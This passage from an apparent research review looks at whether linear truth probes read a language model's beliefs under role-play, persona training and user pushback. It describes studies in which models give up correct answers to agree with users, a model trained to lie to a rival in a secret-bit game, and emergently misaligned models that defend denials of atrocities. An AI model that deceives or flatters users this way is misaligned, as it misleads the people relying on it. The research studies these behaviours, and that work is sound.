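To find the binding parts, Feng and colleagues first removed the difference between the two people's binding parts, so that the model's answers about who lived where were no better than chance. They then looked for small changes to the activations that would restore the right answers, and found that changing 50 of the model's 5,120 dimensions was enough. Swapping two names' activations within those dimensions also made the model swap their countries in its answers.

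They trained the probes on simple template sentences and tested them on passages describing two people with six facts. The table reports the Jaccard index, which is the number of propositions in both the decoded and correct sets divided by the number in either. A decoded set with five of the six correct propositions and one wrong one scores 5/7 = 0.71.

| Passage and condition | Model's own answers | Propositional probes |
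|---|---|---|
| Template sentences | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Short stories | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Template sentences after "Always answer the opposite" | 0.49 | 0.99 |
| Spanish stories | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Spanish stories, model trained to answer wrongly in Spanish | 0.00 | 0.68 |

When the model's answers didn't match the passage, the decoded propositions mostly still did. The model had represented who lived where but failed to report it, so this readout wasn't following the expected answer. The probes read the model's activations on the passage, before any question was asked, so the error may arise only when the model answers.

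This is good evidence that the model stores what the text says, though it could also believe the passage, since it had no other information about these people. Repetition alone can't explain the result, because both names and both countries appear in every passage. Word order may contribute, since the binding dimensions partly reflect it, but the similarity scores also grouped the words correctly in a sentence that listed both names before both countries.

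The store can itself contain mistakes. When a passage gave people genders that went against stereotypes about their jobs, the probes became less accurate, although the model's answers lost more accuracy. The similarity scores were also less clear with three people than with two.

The method doesn't represent whether the text asserts or denies a link between a person and a country. It assigns every country it detects to a name, so "Alice has never lived in Laos" could produce the same proposition as "Alice lives in Laos." It also doesn't record who made each claim, which is necessary for tracking commitments in a dialogue.

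## Does taking a role change what the model represents as true?

Taking a role can reverse a truth probe's scores in some conversations and barely change them in others. Lampinen and colleagues found that scores reversed for claims about chakras and about a model's own consciousness. Sturgeon and colleagues had models play historical figures such as Charles Darwin and found that the figures' false beliefs still scored as false. Both results can be right, because the two groups read the activations in different places, set up the role differently and tested claims about different subjects.

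### Conversations that reverse the readout

Lampinen and colleagues ran most of their tests on Gemma 3 27B, using two groups of yes/no questions. General questions, such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?", should have the same answer in any conversation. Topic questions, such as "Do you experience qualia?", which asks whether the model has subjective experiences, concern the subject of one conversation. A language model drafted the questions and then rewrote each one so that the opposite answer was correct. This made "Yes" and "No" correct equally often, so a probe couldn't succeed by detecting the word "Yes".

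To score a question, the researchers gave the model "Yes" and "No" in turn as its own reply and read the activation at that one-word answer. Their probe was a logistic regression trained on 90% of the general questions. It gives each answer a score φ, which is the value w·h + b before the logistic function. The margin adds up the differences between correct and wrong answers:

margin = Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)]

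Here q is a question, a⁺ is its correct answer and a⁻ is its wrong one. Suppose that for "Is Sydney the capital of Australia?" the probe gives "No" a score of 2.0 and "Yes" a score of −1.5. The question then adds 3.5 to the margin. If "No" scores −0.5 and "Yes" scores 1.0 after a conversation, the question adds −1.5, because the probe now scores the wrong answer higher. A change that shifts both scores equally, as chat formatting can, does not affect the margin.

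A simple game showed that the first version of this probe was unreliable. A user announces that it is opposite day, and the model plays along and answers two questions wrongly, for example by placing the Fortune 500 companies in Antarctica. The probe separated true and false answers to other questions less well after the announcement, and it ranked false answers above true ones after the two wrong answers. A probe for ethical questions also reversed, and Qwen3 14B showed the same pattern.

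The probe was trained on conversations in which the true answer was also the one the model was supposed to give. *The Truth Was Never Gone* isolates this problem in a game where a model has to report a secret bit, 0 or 1, truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. In a version of Gemma 2 9B trained on the game with rewards, a probe trained only on conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals. It was almost always wrong about the bit, but it would have scored 0.994 as a detector of the answer the game required. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the model still held the information. However, that probe had about twice as many training examples, and it may have found only a copy of the bit, which was stated in the prompt.

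Lampinen and colleagues fixed their probe in a similar way, by adding opposite-day versions of the general questions to the training data and labelling them with the real answers. They also chose a layer where the probe still worked on general questions during the conversations they wanted to study, so a reversal on the topic questions wouldn't just mean that the probe had stopped working.

They then replayed two conversations to Gemma. In the first, published in 2024 by team member Murray Shanahan and a co-author, a user and a model discuss whether the model is conscious. In the second, the model describes the spiritual power of chakras, which some traditions regard as energy centres in the body, and ends up describing itself as a god. In both, the margin for the topic questions went from positive to negative, while the margin for general questions stayed roughly the same.

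The model's own answers changed in a similar way. The table gives the percentage of questions that Gemma answered correctly.

| Questions | No conversation | Opposite day | After consciousness conversation | After chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | not tested |
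| Chakras | 77.8% | not tested | not tested | 0% |

To score answers to the consciousness questions as correct or incorrect, Lampinen and colleagues had to assume that Gemma has no subjective experience. The drop from 86.4% to 36.4% therefore means that the model changed its answers, but not necessarily that the new ones are wrong. The answers to the chakra questions are less disputed, and the model got all of them wrong by the end. Its answers about its own identity also got worse in that conversation, perhaps because it had just been calling itself a god.

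The reversal appeared about a third of the way through the model, as soon as a probe could reliably separate true from false answers, and it remained in later layers. It also appeared with a different way of training the probe. Contrast-consistent search, which needs no labels, often did worse than chance on topic questions after the conversations, though it was less dependable overall because it sometimes failed on general questions too.

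The reversal seems to depend on model size. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma model showed a similar but weaker reversal, and the 4-billion-parameter model changed little. This doesn't prove that larger models have less stable representations, because the smallest model may make less use of a long conversation.

Lampinen and colleagues also ran the consciousness conversation live, repeating the user's messages with small changes to fit Gemma's replies. The margin reversed in much the same way. This tests whether Gemma's own wording has the same effect, but not whether authorship itself has an effect, because a model computes the same activations for the same text no matter who wrote it.

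### What the opposite-day training can't rule out

The probe whose output reversed in these conversations had already learned to ignore opposite-day instructions. This rules out one simple version of the expected-answer reading, in which the probe detects whichever answer the instructions call for, but it doesn't rule out the other versions.

Like the wrong-answers quiz, opposite day calls for false answers that nobody would hold the model to afterwards. Because the opposite-day training data contain no sincere false claims, they separate the truth from answers given as part of a game, but not from what a speaker sincerely claims. A probe that followed the speaker's sincere claims could therefore pass the opposite-day test and still reverse in the chakras conversation, where the model presents its false claims in earnest.

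The results with the older probe, which was trained without opposite day, support this distinction. It reversed in the two conversations about as much as the newer probe, which was trained to ignore opposite day. If the same feature had caused the reversals on opposite day and in the conversations, that training should have weakened both.

The expected-answer reading could still be correct if a model represents "the answer this character would give" differently from "the answer this instruction requires". A probe could then learn to ignore the instruction and still respond to the character.

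### Arguments, stories and self-criticism

Lampinen and colleagues varied the conversation in three more ways, which helps to separate the readings.

In the first, two copies of a language model debate whether they are conscious, one on each side. After a few turns, the readout for the consciousness questions swung depending on which side the model was playing. In the second, the model writes a science-fiction story at the user's request, and the questions come afterwards. A story about a civilisation inside the sun hardly changed the readout. A story about a conscious language model that shares Gemma's name changed it somewhat more, but much less than the conversations did.

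The third variation adds one exchange to the end of the chakras conversation. The user says that the model has been under evaluation and asks it to report anything problematic in its replies. The model replies that its earlier claims were misleading. The margin for the chakra questions then moved considerably back towards the correct answers but didn't fully recover.

The table sets these results against what each reading predicts for the topic questions.

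| Reading | Chakras conversation | Two-sided argument | Story | Self-criticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World truth | no change | no change | no change | no change |
| Lasting model belief | reverses if the model changes its mind | no regular swings | little change | may return |
| Common ground | reverses | no swings | little change | returns |
| Current speaker's commitments | reverses | swings | little change | returns |
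| Expected answer | reverses | swings | little change | returns |
| **Observed** | reversed | swung | changed little | partly returned |

World truth can't explain these results, because the facts about chakras didn't change during the conversation. The probe may still follow the truth on general questions, where the margin stayed positive.

The model could have formed a lasting belief in the claims during the chakras conversation, particularly since its answers changed along with the readout. A lasting belief does not explain the argument well, because the model would have to change its mind every time the speaker changed. If beliefs come in fragments, each side of the argument could activate a different one. That would fit the swings in the readout, but the states would then not guide the model across settings, as a belief of its own should.

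The idea that the probe tracks common ground fits the chakras conversation, where the user and model agree, but not the argument about consciousness. Neither side of that argument accepts the other's view, so neither view enters the common ground, and the readings of a common-ground probe would not swing.

The swings fit the commitments reading only if the probe reads the current speaker's commitments. Each side stays committed to its view while the other talks, so a probe that read everyone's commitments together would give the same score throughout. The story result also fits, because an author doesn't vouch for what happens in a story. The self-criticism fits too, because it works as a retraction. If it retracted only some of the earlier claims, that could explain why only some of the original answers came back, though other explanations are possible.

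The expected-answer reading makes the same predictions. The side defending machine consciousness would be expected to answer "Yes" to a question about qualia, and its opponent "No". A user who asks a factual question after a story usually wants a factual answer. Tran also found that a probe's readout varied with the answer a model kept after a user objected. None of these experiments separates what a speaker has vouched for from what they are likely to say next.

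After the self-criticism, the margin for general questions shrank, which neither reading easily explains. The model still answered 94.8% of these questions correctly and had taken back nothing about them. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that criticising itself made the model less confident in its other answers. The smaller margin could still fit the expected-answer reading if the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" moved closer together but the same answer remained more likely.

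The stories are clearer evidence against the explanation that repetition moved the readout. They discuss their subjects at length, so if repeating the relevant words were enough, the stories should have moved the readout as much as the conversations did.

Lampinen and colleagues favor the role-play view, and the two-sided argument is their best evidence for it. They also cite the similar results from live and replayed conversations, but this evidence is weaker because text could change a model's beliefs no matter who wrote it.

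Training can also make a model act on a claim only when it is playing a particular character. *To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?* reports on a model trained on documents stating that Qwen3 believes some false claim. The model acted as though it believed the claim when the system prompt called it Qwen3, but not otherwise. We can't tell from this behavior whether a truth probe would show the same pattern.

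### Steering changes direction with the conversation

If the truth direction had a fixed meaning, pushing activations along it should affect the model's answers predictably. Lampinen and colleagues tested a related direction by training a probe on the token just before the answer to predict whether the answer was "Yes" or "No", then steering along the probe's direction. They couldn't use the readout at the answer token because by then the model already has its answer.

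With no earlier conversation, steering made the model more likely to answer "Yes" to both the consciousness and the chakra questions. It had a similar effect after the conversation about consciousness. After the conversation about chakras, the same steering made the model more likely to answer "No".

One possible explanation is that the direction still represented the true answer and the character tended to contradict it. Pushing towards "the true answer is Yes" would then produce a "No", much as it should on opposite day. This would fit the model's score of 0% on the chakra questions, but the experiment doesn't test it. The result is also weak evidence about the original readout, because activations before and after an answer can represent different things. Someone who tests steering in one long conversation can't assume it will have the same effect in another.

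### Historical characters keep their modern facts

Sturgeon and colleagues set up roles in a different way. They used 15 historical characters, including Darwin, Marie Curie and Alan Turing, because history gives a good idea of what each one would have believed. They then sorted statements by whether they are true today and whether the character would have endorsed them. These are examples for Darwin:

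| | Darwin would endorse | Darwin would reject |
|---|---|---|
| **False today** | Light travels through an ether that fills space | The Sun orbits the Earth |
| **True today** | Species evolve by natural selection | The continents drift |

The most useful comparison is between the two false statements. A probe that tracks the facts should score both as false, while one that tracks the character's view should score the ether claim as true and the claim about the Sun as false.

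The researchers gave the models their roles by several methods:

- **Prompting.** A system prompt described the character's period, knowledge and way of speaking.
- **Examples.** The conversation began with up to 32 questions and answers about the character's life, without naming the character.
- **Persona fine-tuning.** They trained the model on replies written in the character's voice.
- **Character training.** They used Open Character Training, a method for giving a model a more lasting character.

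For comparison, they trained models to show emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model behave badly much more widely. Their examples were mostly bad medical advice. These models were not playing a historical character, so the test claims included denials of atrocities and praise for the people responsible.

To compare methods, Sturgeon and colleagues rescaled the probe's scores so that 0 is the average for false statements and 1 is the average for true ones. The table gives their main results for Llama 3.3 70B. For the two persona methods, the shift is the rise in scores for falsehoods the character would endorse, minus the rise for other falsehoods. For emergent misalignment, it is the rise in scores for the claims about atrocities. The last column shows how often the model maintained a false claim after a challenge such as "Are you sure? Many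 experts disagree."

| Method | Shift towards true | False claims defended |
|---|---|---|
| Persona fine-tuning | +0.05 | 14.2% |
| Character training | +0.124 | 62% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% |

All the shifts are well below 1, so none of the methods moved the false claims to where true ones usually score. The order of the shifts is informative, but the exact differences aren't, because the researchers measured character training at layer 30 and emergent misalignment at layer 56. At layer 56, character training gave +0.201 and persona fine-tuning showed no shift towards true. Layer 56 is also the safer choice, because Llama's truth probe, trained on plain text, fell to chance on chat-formatted statements around layer 30.

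The models did play their parts. Llama spoke as the character in every test reply when given a system prompt, and in 98.4% of replies after fine-tuning. Speaking as Darwin, the fine-tuned model readily stated that the ether carries light. When a user said that many experts disagreed, it stayed in character, admitted that it was not a physicist, and withdrew the claim.

That retreat could be part of playing the role, because the prompt described Darwin as modest and willing to acknowledge uncertainty. The rates across different kinds of claim are better evidence. Models with persona fine-tuning defended 64.9% of the true statements their characters would have endorsed, but only 14.2% of the false statements the characters would have endorsed. They defended 0.5% of the false statements the characters would have rejected. So the role had some effect on which claims the models defended, but modern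 knowledge had a much larger effect.

Character training had a stronger effect, raising the rate of defence to 62% for falsehoods the character would endorse, compared with 13.5% for other falsehoods. It also made Llama deny modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model.

*How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?* argues that existing tests can't distinguish a model that believes a claim from one that plays the role of a believer. A model that defends a claim may just be playing a stubborn character. Slocum and colleagues' belief-depth tests also check whether a model uses a claim in later reasoning, and Sturgeon and colleagues adapted both parts. Models with persona fine-tuning reasoned in line with their characters' false beliefs 34.5% of the time. A convincing actor could do this too, so the result is only partial evidence of belief.

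Agreement between the two methods provides some further support. Models with persona fine-tuning defended statements about 7% of the time when the statements scored one standard deviation below average on the probe, and 27% of the time when they scored one standard deviation above. The correlation was weak, at 0.21, but it remained when the researchers looked at how much training had changed each statement's score. This makes it less likely that the relationship is due entirely to statements that sounded plausible before training.

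### The smaller effect of a prompt

A prompt alone still had a selective effect. Sturgeon and colleagues measured it as a gap:

gap = (change for falsehoods the character would endorse) − (change for other falsehoods)

At layer 56 of Llama, a system prompt produced a gap of +0.86 in the probe's original units, and the gap was positive for all 15 characters. The gap can be positive without the ether claim starting to score as true. At layer 30, the prompt lowered the scores of every kind of statement, but falsehoods that the character would endorse fell by 0.91 and other falsehoods by 1.88, which gives a gap of +0.97. In Qwen3 8B, the effect of a prompt was small, and it was positive for only 9 of the 15 characters.

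Some of this effect may depend little on the character. In Llama, 32 facts about the right person's life gave a gap of +0.88 at layer 30, facts about the other historical figures gave +0.67, and neutral encyclopedia facts gave about +0.33. Any conversation about the past may make old theories score a little higher, and facts about the particular person may add only a little more. In Qwen3 8B, however, only facts about the right person gave a positive gap.

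Sturgeon and colleagues also trained a separate probe to distinguish falsehoods the character would endorse from those it would reject. It was 95.2% accurate, and its direction was almost exactly at right angles to the truth direction. So the model's activations can differ between a false claim Darwin would accept and one he would reject while the truth score barely changes. The separate probe may partly detect how plausible an old theory sounds, but the result makes it unlikely that the truth probe was mainly detecting what the character would say.

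These results fit world truth or model belief better than a record of the conversation. The test statement appeared in the user's turn, so a probe for the user's commitments should have scored the ether claim and the claim about the Sun alike. If the user and Darwin shared the common knowledge of Darwin's time, a probe for common ground should have scored the ether claim as true. The expected-answer reading could explain the small gap between the two scores, because a claim about the ether fits a conversation with Darwin better than a claim that the Sun orbits the Earth.

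Emergent misalignment helps separate belief from world truth. The harmful training made false claims about atrocities score higher on the probe, although the facts hadn't changed, and the model also defended those claims and reasoned from them. The model often defended ordinary factual falsehoods too, but their probe scores rose by only 0.01, so its tendency to defend a claim must partly reflect a general tendency not to back down. But it defended its harmful falsehoods more often than ordinary truths (56% against 35%), so this general tendency can't be the whole explanation.

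With the same number of training examples, a model trained to speak as the mathematician Ada Lovelace defended 3.3% of its false claims, while a model with emergent misalignment defended 45.8%, so a longer training run doesn't explain the difference. Sturgeon and colleagues suggest that persona training points a model to a character it can already play, whereas the harmful training changes its view of the world. That is plausible, but the two models also learned from very different content.

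### Why the two papers seem to disagree

The experiments differ in several ways that could each affect the readout.

| | Lampinen and colleagues | Sturgeon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Place of the reading | a one-word answer in the assistant's turn | a full statement in the user's turn |
| How the role begins | builds up over a conversation | a prompt, examples or extra training |
| Claims | chakras and the model's consciousness | mostly old science and history |
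| Probe's training data | questions in chat format, including opposite day | plain statements |
| Measure | correct answer against wrong answer | one kind of falsehood against another |

Position could explain the difference, since the assistant's answer is the current speaker's own claim, while the user's statement is someone else's. A probe that tracked the current speaker's commitments, or how well an answer fits, could reverse on the assistant's answer and hardly change on the user's statement. But Sturgeon and colleagues saw no significant change when they moved their statements into the assistant's turn, so position probably isn't the whole explanation. The form of the answer may also matter. In experiments by Slocum and colleagues, claims from a prompt scored as true more strongly in multiple-choice answers than in full sentences, although both were in the assistant's turn.

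The subject matter is another possible cause. Before any conversation, Gemma answered 99% of general questions correctly, but only 86.4% of those about consciousness and 77.8% of those about chakras. A conversation may more easily change a representation that was less settled to begin with. The models in Sturgeon and colleagues' study had learned from a lot of text explaining why old theories such as the ether are wrong.

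The closest existing comparison comes from von Klinski and colleagues, who read the assistant's own answers while it played a character. They used 15 characters, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a wizard from the Harry Potter books. Each character answered about 100 questions where its view conflicts with the facts, and the researchers checked the answers by hand.

At first, every false answer followed a character prompt and every true answer followed a prompt for a helpful assistant, so a probe could have succeeded just by detecting the prompt. The researchers therefore placed the true and false answers after the same character prompt and scored them again. The table gives the AUROC for this stricter test.

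| Probe's training data | Token read | Llama 3.3 70B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain statements | last word or punctuation mark | 0.607 | 0.823 |
| Statements in chat format | end of the turn | 0.885 | 0.668 |
| The same, plus questions with orders to answer wrongly | end of the turn | 0.976 | 0.900 |

Small choices of method changed the results substantially. With the plain-statement probe on Llama, reading the marker at the end of the turn instead of the last token of the statement raised the AUROC from 0.607 to 0.898. Two researchers studying the same role in the same model could therefore disagree about whether the model still distinguishes true answers from false ones.

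The probe in the last row is the most relevant to the disagreement, because its extra questions work much like Lampinen and colleagues' opposite-day training. It still ranked most true answers above false ones in Gemma 3 27B, the model whose readout reversed in the chakras conversation. So reading the assistant's answers while it plays a role doesn't by itself reverse a probe with this kind of training. The result was weaker for the Harry Potter wizard (0.693), perhaps because the model has learned many facts that are true only in that fictional world.

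Von Klinski and colleagues also tested whether a probe tracks a character's unstated belief. In the prompt, Nora privately thinks 7 × 6 is 13 and rejects 42, and the reply is allowed to agree or disagree with her. Nobody has publicly vouched for 13, so a probe for commitments should not favor it. In Gemma 3, the chat-format probe without the extra questions had an AUROC of 0.000, so it always ranked 13 above 42. The probe with the extra questions scored 0.999. The first probe seems to have tracked Nora's view, or the answer a model playing Nora would be likely to give, while the second tracked the arithmetic. Llama's chat-format probe scored 0.791, so the same training data can produce a different readout in another model.

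These tests used a single question and answer, whereas the reversals Lampinen and colleagues reported developed over several turns. To settle the disagreement, researchers would need to use the same model, probe and claims throughout, and score every false claim alongside its true counterpart. The claims would include old scientific theories as well as claims about the model itself. Researchers would set up each role once with a short prompt and once through a long conversation. In both cases, they would apply the probe to each claim as a statement by the user and as an answer by the assistant.

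If long conversations reversed the readout in both positions, the likely cause would be the gradual build-up of the role. If the readout reversed only in the assistant's answers, the probe would more likely be reading the current speaker's commitments or the expected answer than a change in the model's beliefs. If it reversed only for claims about the model itself, most of the apparent conflict between the papers would be explained by the different subjects of the claims they tested.

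## When a user objects, does the readout follow the truth or the answer the model keeps?

A truth probe's score can rise both when a model switches to the right answer and when it repeats a wrong one. Tran found this by asking models factual questions and then sending a second message that objected, agreed or asked again. The models weren't playing characters, so a change of role can't explain the rise here, though it might in the chakras conversation. But in a stricter test, the rise remained in only two of six models.

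### What in a message changes the answer?

Studies of sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with their users, often use messages such as "You're wrong, it's Sydney." Such a message contains both an objection and an answer, and either could change the model's reply. Tran varied the two separately. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-7B on 200 trivia questions. The model first answered 119 of them correctly and 81 incorrectly.

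| User's second message | Wrong answers that became right | Right answers that became wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Asks again | 0 | 5 |
| Agrees with the model | 2 | 8 |
| Objects without naming an answer | 12 | 71 |
| States the right answer | 57 | 10 |
| Objects and states the right answer | 65 | 15 |
| States a wrong answer | 1 | 77 |
| Objects and states a wrong answer | 0 | 30 |

Stating the right answer corrected 57 of the 81 errors, and adding an objection raised this only to 65. After an objection alone, the model abandoned 71 right answers and corrected only 12 wrong ones. Across the other models and sets of questions, an objection that stated the right answer corrected at least four times as many errors as asking again or agreeing did.

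In Farkas and Bruce's terms, a user who states an answer commits to it and proposes adding it to the common ground, while a user who says "I think that's wrong" proposes only that the model's answer is wrong. A model that adopts the user's answer might believe the user, accept the answer for the sake of the conversation, or copy the words.

*It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (Du, Wastl and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of phrasings. It expressed 3,462 false claims in 19 ways and asked 18 models yes/no questions about them. Commands such as "Remember that London is the capital of France", appeals to authority, and formal or child-directed language were especially persuasive. Counterfactuals, weak wording such as "might be", and reports of someone else's belief were especially unpersuasive.

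Part of this ranking fits a model that tracks what speakers commit to. A user who says "My brother believes the capital of France is London" hasn't committed to that belief. But speaking like a parent to a child doesn't commit a speaker more than stating the claim plainly, so style must have a separate effect.

Hedging made little difference in Tran's dialogues, where "I think it's" followed by the right answer worked about as well as a flat statement. The two results may differ because Du and colleagues used only false claims, which a model can reject if it knows the right answer.

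Claiming expertise also seems to matter less than citing a source. In *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025), models agreed with a user's wrong opinion 63.7% of the time on average. Describing the user as a beginner or an expert changed the rate by no more than 4.4 percentage points for any model.

### The score rises on errors too

Tran fitted a linear probe to predict whether a model's first answer was right, then used the same probe, unchanged, to score the answers to the second message. A probe refitted after the second message might have learned a different feature, and its scores wouldn't have been comparable with the first ones.

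The table gives average changes in the score for Qwen2.5-7B.

| User's message | Model's response | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Asks again | keeps its wrong answer | +0.38 |
| Objects and states the right answer | switches to it | +0.64 |
| Objects and states the right answer | is still wrong | +0.27 |
| Objects and states a wrong answer | is still wrong | +0.27 |
| Objects and states a wrong answer | gives up its right answer | −0.35 |

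Tran concludes that the probe's score follows the answer the model keeps rather than the truth. If the score followed the truth, it should have risen only when the model switched to the right answer.

The probe also became worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones. On questions it hadn't seen in training, its AUROC fell from 0.848 for the first answers to 0.649 after the user objected and suggested a wrong answer.

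The model could still distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Tran asked it whether its own answer was true and recorded the probability it gave to "true". This measure had an AUROC of 0.852 before the objection and 0.862 after it. But the AUROC for the likelihood of the answer's text fell from 0.852 to 0.630, much as the probe's did.

The changes in the table come from questions on which Tran had fitted the probe. The probe separated right from wrong answers perfectly on those questions, so the wrong answers started with scores near 0 that could hardly fall. Tran therefore refitted it in five rounds, each time scoring only questions left out of the training data. The scores of errors that Qwen2.5-7B kept when the user asked again still rose by 0.32, and the scores of those that Llama 3 8B kept rose by 0.20. The rise in Qwen2-7B was too small to distinguish from zero, and the scores fell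 in Mistral 7B and Phi-4. In Qwen2.5-14B, they fell when the user asked again and rose when the user agreed.

The result is also exploratory. Tran registered two hypotheses about persuasion before generating any data, but neither passed its test, and the pattern in the probe's scores emerged afterwards. Tran ran no steering experiments, so we don't know whether the feature the probe detects affects the model's answers.

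### Confidence and standing behind an answer

A model's stated confidence isn't a reliable guide to truth either. In Kumaran (2026), *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, eight models answered questions and rated their confidence. Later, each model saw its answer again and chose whether to give it to a user or say "I don't know". Stated confidence predicted this choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right, by 0.16 in AUROC on average. The calibrated probability of the answer predicted the choice and the answer's correctness about equally well.

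This gap could arise even if stated confidence tracked only the truth. If a model withholds every answer below some level of confidence, its confidence will be a very good predictor of whether it answers, even if many of its confident answers are wrong. Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence explained by the answer's probability. In the four models that answered without written reasoning, the remainder still predicted whether the model answered (median AUROC 0.64) but not whether the answer was correct (0.49).

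Probes gave a similar result in Gemma 4 31B. Just after the model answered, and before it was told it would have a choice, a probe predicted the choice with an AUROC of 0.94. A probe for correctness reached only 0.66, and the two probes' weight vectors were almost orthogonal (cosine −0.01). At the end of the question, before the model answered, the AUROC for predicting the choice was only 0.68, so most of this signal appeared once there was an answer to evaluate.

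Kumaran then tested whether a related direction affects whether the model withholds an answer. He took the direction that separates high from low stated confidence, removed the part it shared with the answer's probability, and steered along the rest. Pushing towards low confidence made the model withhold more answers. Pushing towards high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because the model withheld only about 15% of its answers without steering. Steering along the part of the answer-probability direction not shared with stated confidence also changed how often the model withheld answers, so stated confidence isn't the only influence.

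Kumaran uses "commitment" to mean a willingness to stand behind an answer, not a public claim already made. The first meaning better describes the state Kumaran measured, because that state existed before the model chose whether to give the user its answer.

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, found a similar separation in smaller models. In Qwen2.5-7B, they trained one probe to estimate how often the model would answer a question correctly over 50 attempts, and another to predict its stated confidence. The cosine similarity between the two probes' weight vectors was below 0.04 in every layer.

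The relationship also depended on the prompt. Miao and Ungar used differences of means instead of these probes and found a cosine of up to +0.26 when the model only rated its confidence. The cosine fell as low as −0.63 when the model solved the problem and rated its confidence together. Steering along the confidence direction changed the models' stated confidence. On trivia questions, it could lower Llama 3.1 8B's average from 48% to 18% or raise it to 88%.

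Stated confidence is therefore a poor way to check what a truth probe measures. But these experiments don't explain Tran's result, because neither included a user who objected, and Tran's probe learned to predict correctness rather than stated confidence or a later choice.

### Does agreeing change what the model represents as true?

When Qwen2.5-7B gave up a right answer for the user's wrong one, the probability it assigned to its current answer being true fell by about 0.85 on average, so it apparently switched without believing the new answer. The truth probe's score fell by only 0.35 in these cases. When the model switched from a wrong answer to the right one, the probability rose by 0.15.

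Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, offers evidence from inside the models for the same view. Pandey identified the attention heads that responded most to whether an isolated statement was true, and those that responded most to whether a user's opinion was correct. Across twelve models, a median of 67% of these heads were the same. Silencing the shared heads in Gemma 2 2B made the model agree with wrong opinions more often, from 28% of the time to 81%, but barely changed its accuracy on isolated statements (69% before, 70% after). The heads seem to help the model resist false claims, but it doesn't seem to need them to judge facts.

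This is good evidence that models often register a user's error, but it doesn't show that they register it every time they agree with the user. Pandey compared average activations after right and wrong opinions, and those averages may include many dialogues in which the model then corrected the user. The signal may also differ from what an ordinary truth probe reads, since probes trained on facts detected sycophantic answers in Llama 3.3 70B little better than chance.

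Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, ran each question with and without a user's wrong opinion to examine how the opinion changes the answer. They then copied the final token's activation from the run without the opinion into the run with it, one layer at a time. In Llama 3.1 8B, copying the activation began to restore the right answer at around layer 12, although the model doesn't select an answer until layer 17.

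The user's opinion therefore biases which answer the model selects, rather than replacing a right answer it had already selected. This is compatible with Pandey's results, because a model can have a signal that the user is wrong without having retrieved the right answer.

Silencing a small set of early heads that carry the user's opinion removed most of Llama's agreement with the user, with little loss of accuracy. These heads do more than copy words. Eight of the ten most influential early heads were the same when the user described the answer without naming it, for example by calling hydrogen "the lightest and most abundant element".

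When the user asked "Are you sure?" without suggesting an answer, only four of the ten heads were the same. Some of the other heads encoded the original right answer, and Chen and colleagues interpret them as suppressing it. This could explain why Tran's models abandoned right answers but rarely corrected wrong ones when the user objected without suggesting an answer.

Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, found a similar mechanism in multiple-choice questions. A few attention heads copy whichever option they attend to, and persuasive text redirects them to the wrong one. This can change the model's answer without changing what it has learned about the facts.

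The mechanism may vary between models. Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, trained probes to detect when a model had given in to a user on a fact or on a matter of opinion. In Gemma 3 12B, a probe trained on one kind worked well on the other, with AUROCs of 0.87 and 0.91. In Llama 3.1 8B, the AUROCs were only 0.61 and 0.70. Because many opinions have no right answer, the shared direction in Gemma probably represents giving in rather than stating a falsehood, but this interpretation may not apply to Llama.

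### What happens after the model gives in?

If a model has come to believe a user's false answer, it should keep giving that answer as long as the user's claim remains its best evidence. Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026), in *Knowledge After Collapse*, tested this with questions that a model had first answered correctly in two wordings. They pressured the model until it adopted a particular false answer, then changed the conversation history and asked the question again. In the final message, they always told the model to answer from its own knowledge and disregard earlier claims.

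Llama 3.2 3B answered 16 of 46 questions correctly with the full history and 42 with a neutral history, so it hadn't lost access to the facts. Other models recovered more easily. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B adopted the false answer to 62 of 67 questions, then answered all 62 correctly in the same conversation.

Even when models didn't recover, they often stopped endorsing the false answer. The five models' 126 responses with the full history included 68 right answers, 36 in which the model hedged or declined to answer, and only 20 that explicitly endorsed the false answer.

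Simple repetition doesn't explain Llama's errors. When Dutta and colleagues removed the pressure but kept the original question and Llama's correct answer, Llama answered only 23 of 46 questions correctly, although it could have repeated that answer. The instruction to disregard earlier claims may have led it to discard its own answer.

In other settings, seeing its earlier answer makes a model more likely to keep it. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025), Gemma 3 12B chose between two latitudes for a city and then received advice attributed to another model. Gemma changed its answer in 13.1% of cases when it could see its first choice, and in 32.5% when "xx" replaced that choice.

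The model had learned the same things about the city in both conditions, so the difference must come from the transcript. Commitment could explain it, because the visible answer is a claim the model has made. But the model could also treat the answer as evidence or copy it.

A model's stated opinions can also change over longer conversations. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-5 changed its stated position in 54.7% of cases after ten rounds of debate about moral dilemmas and safety. Grok 4 did so in 27.2% of cases after reading political texts.

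Geng and colleagues also gave the models tasks in which the choice of a tool implied a position. GPT-5's choices changed in 40.6% of cases after the debates. This is better evidence of a change in belief than words alone, because beliefs should also guide actions. But when GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 faced one-sided persuasion, their stated positions changed early, while their choices kept changing as the conversation grew longer. The models might have agreed only in words at first, or persuasion might take longer to affect actions. Geng and colleagues didn't measure activations, so a truth probe might have followed either the stated positions or the choices.

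### Commitment, stable belief or repetition?

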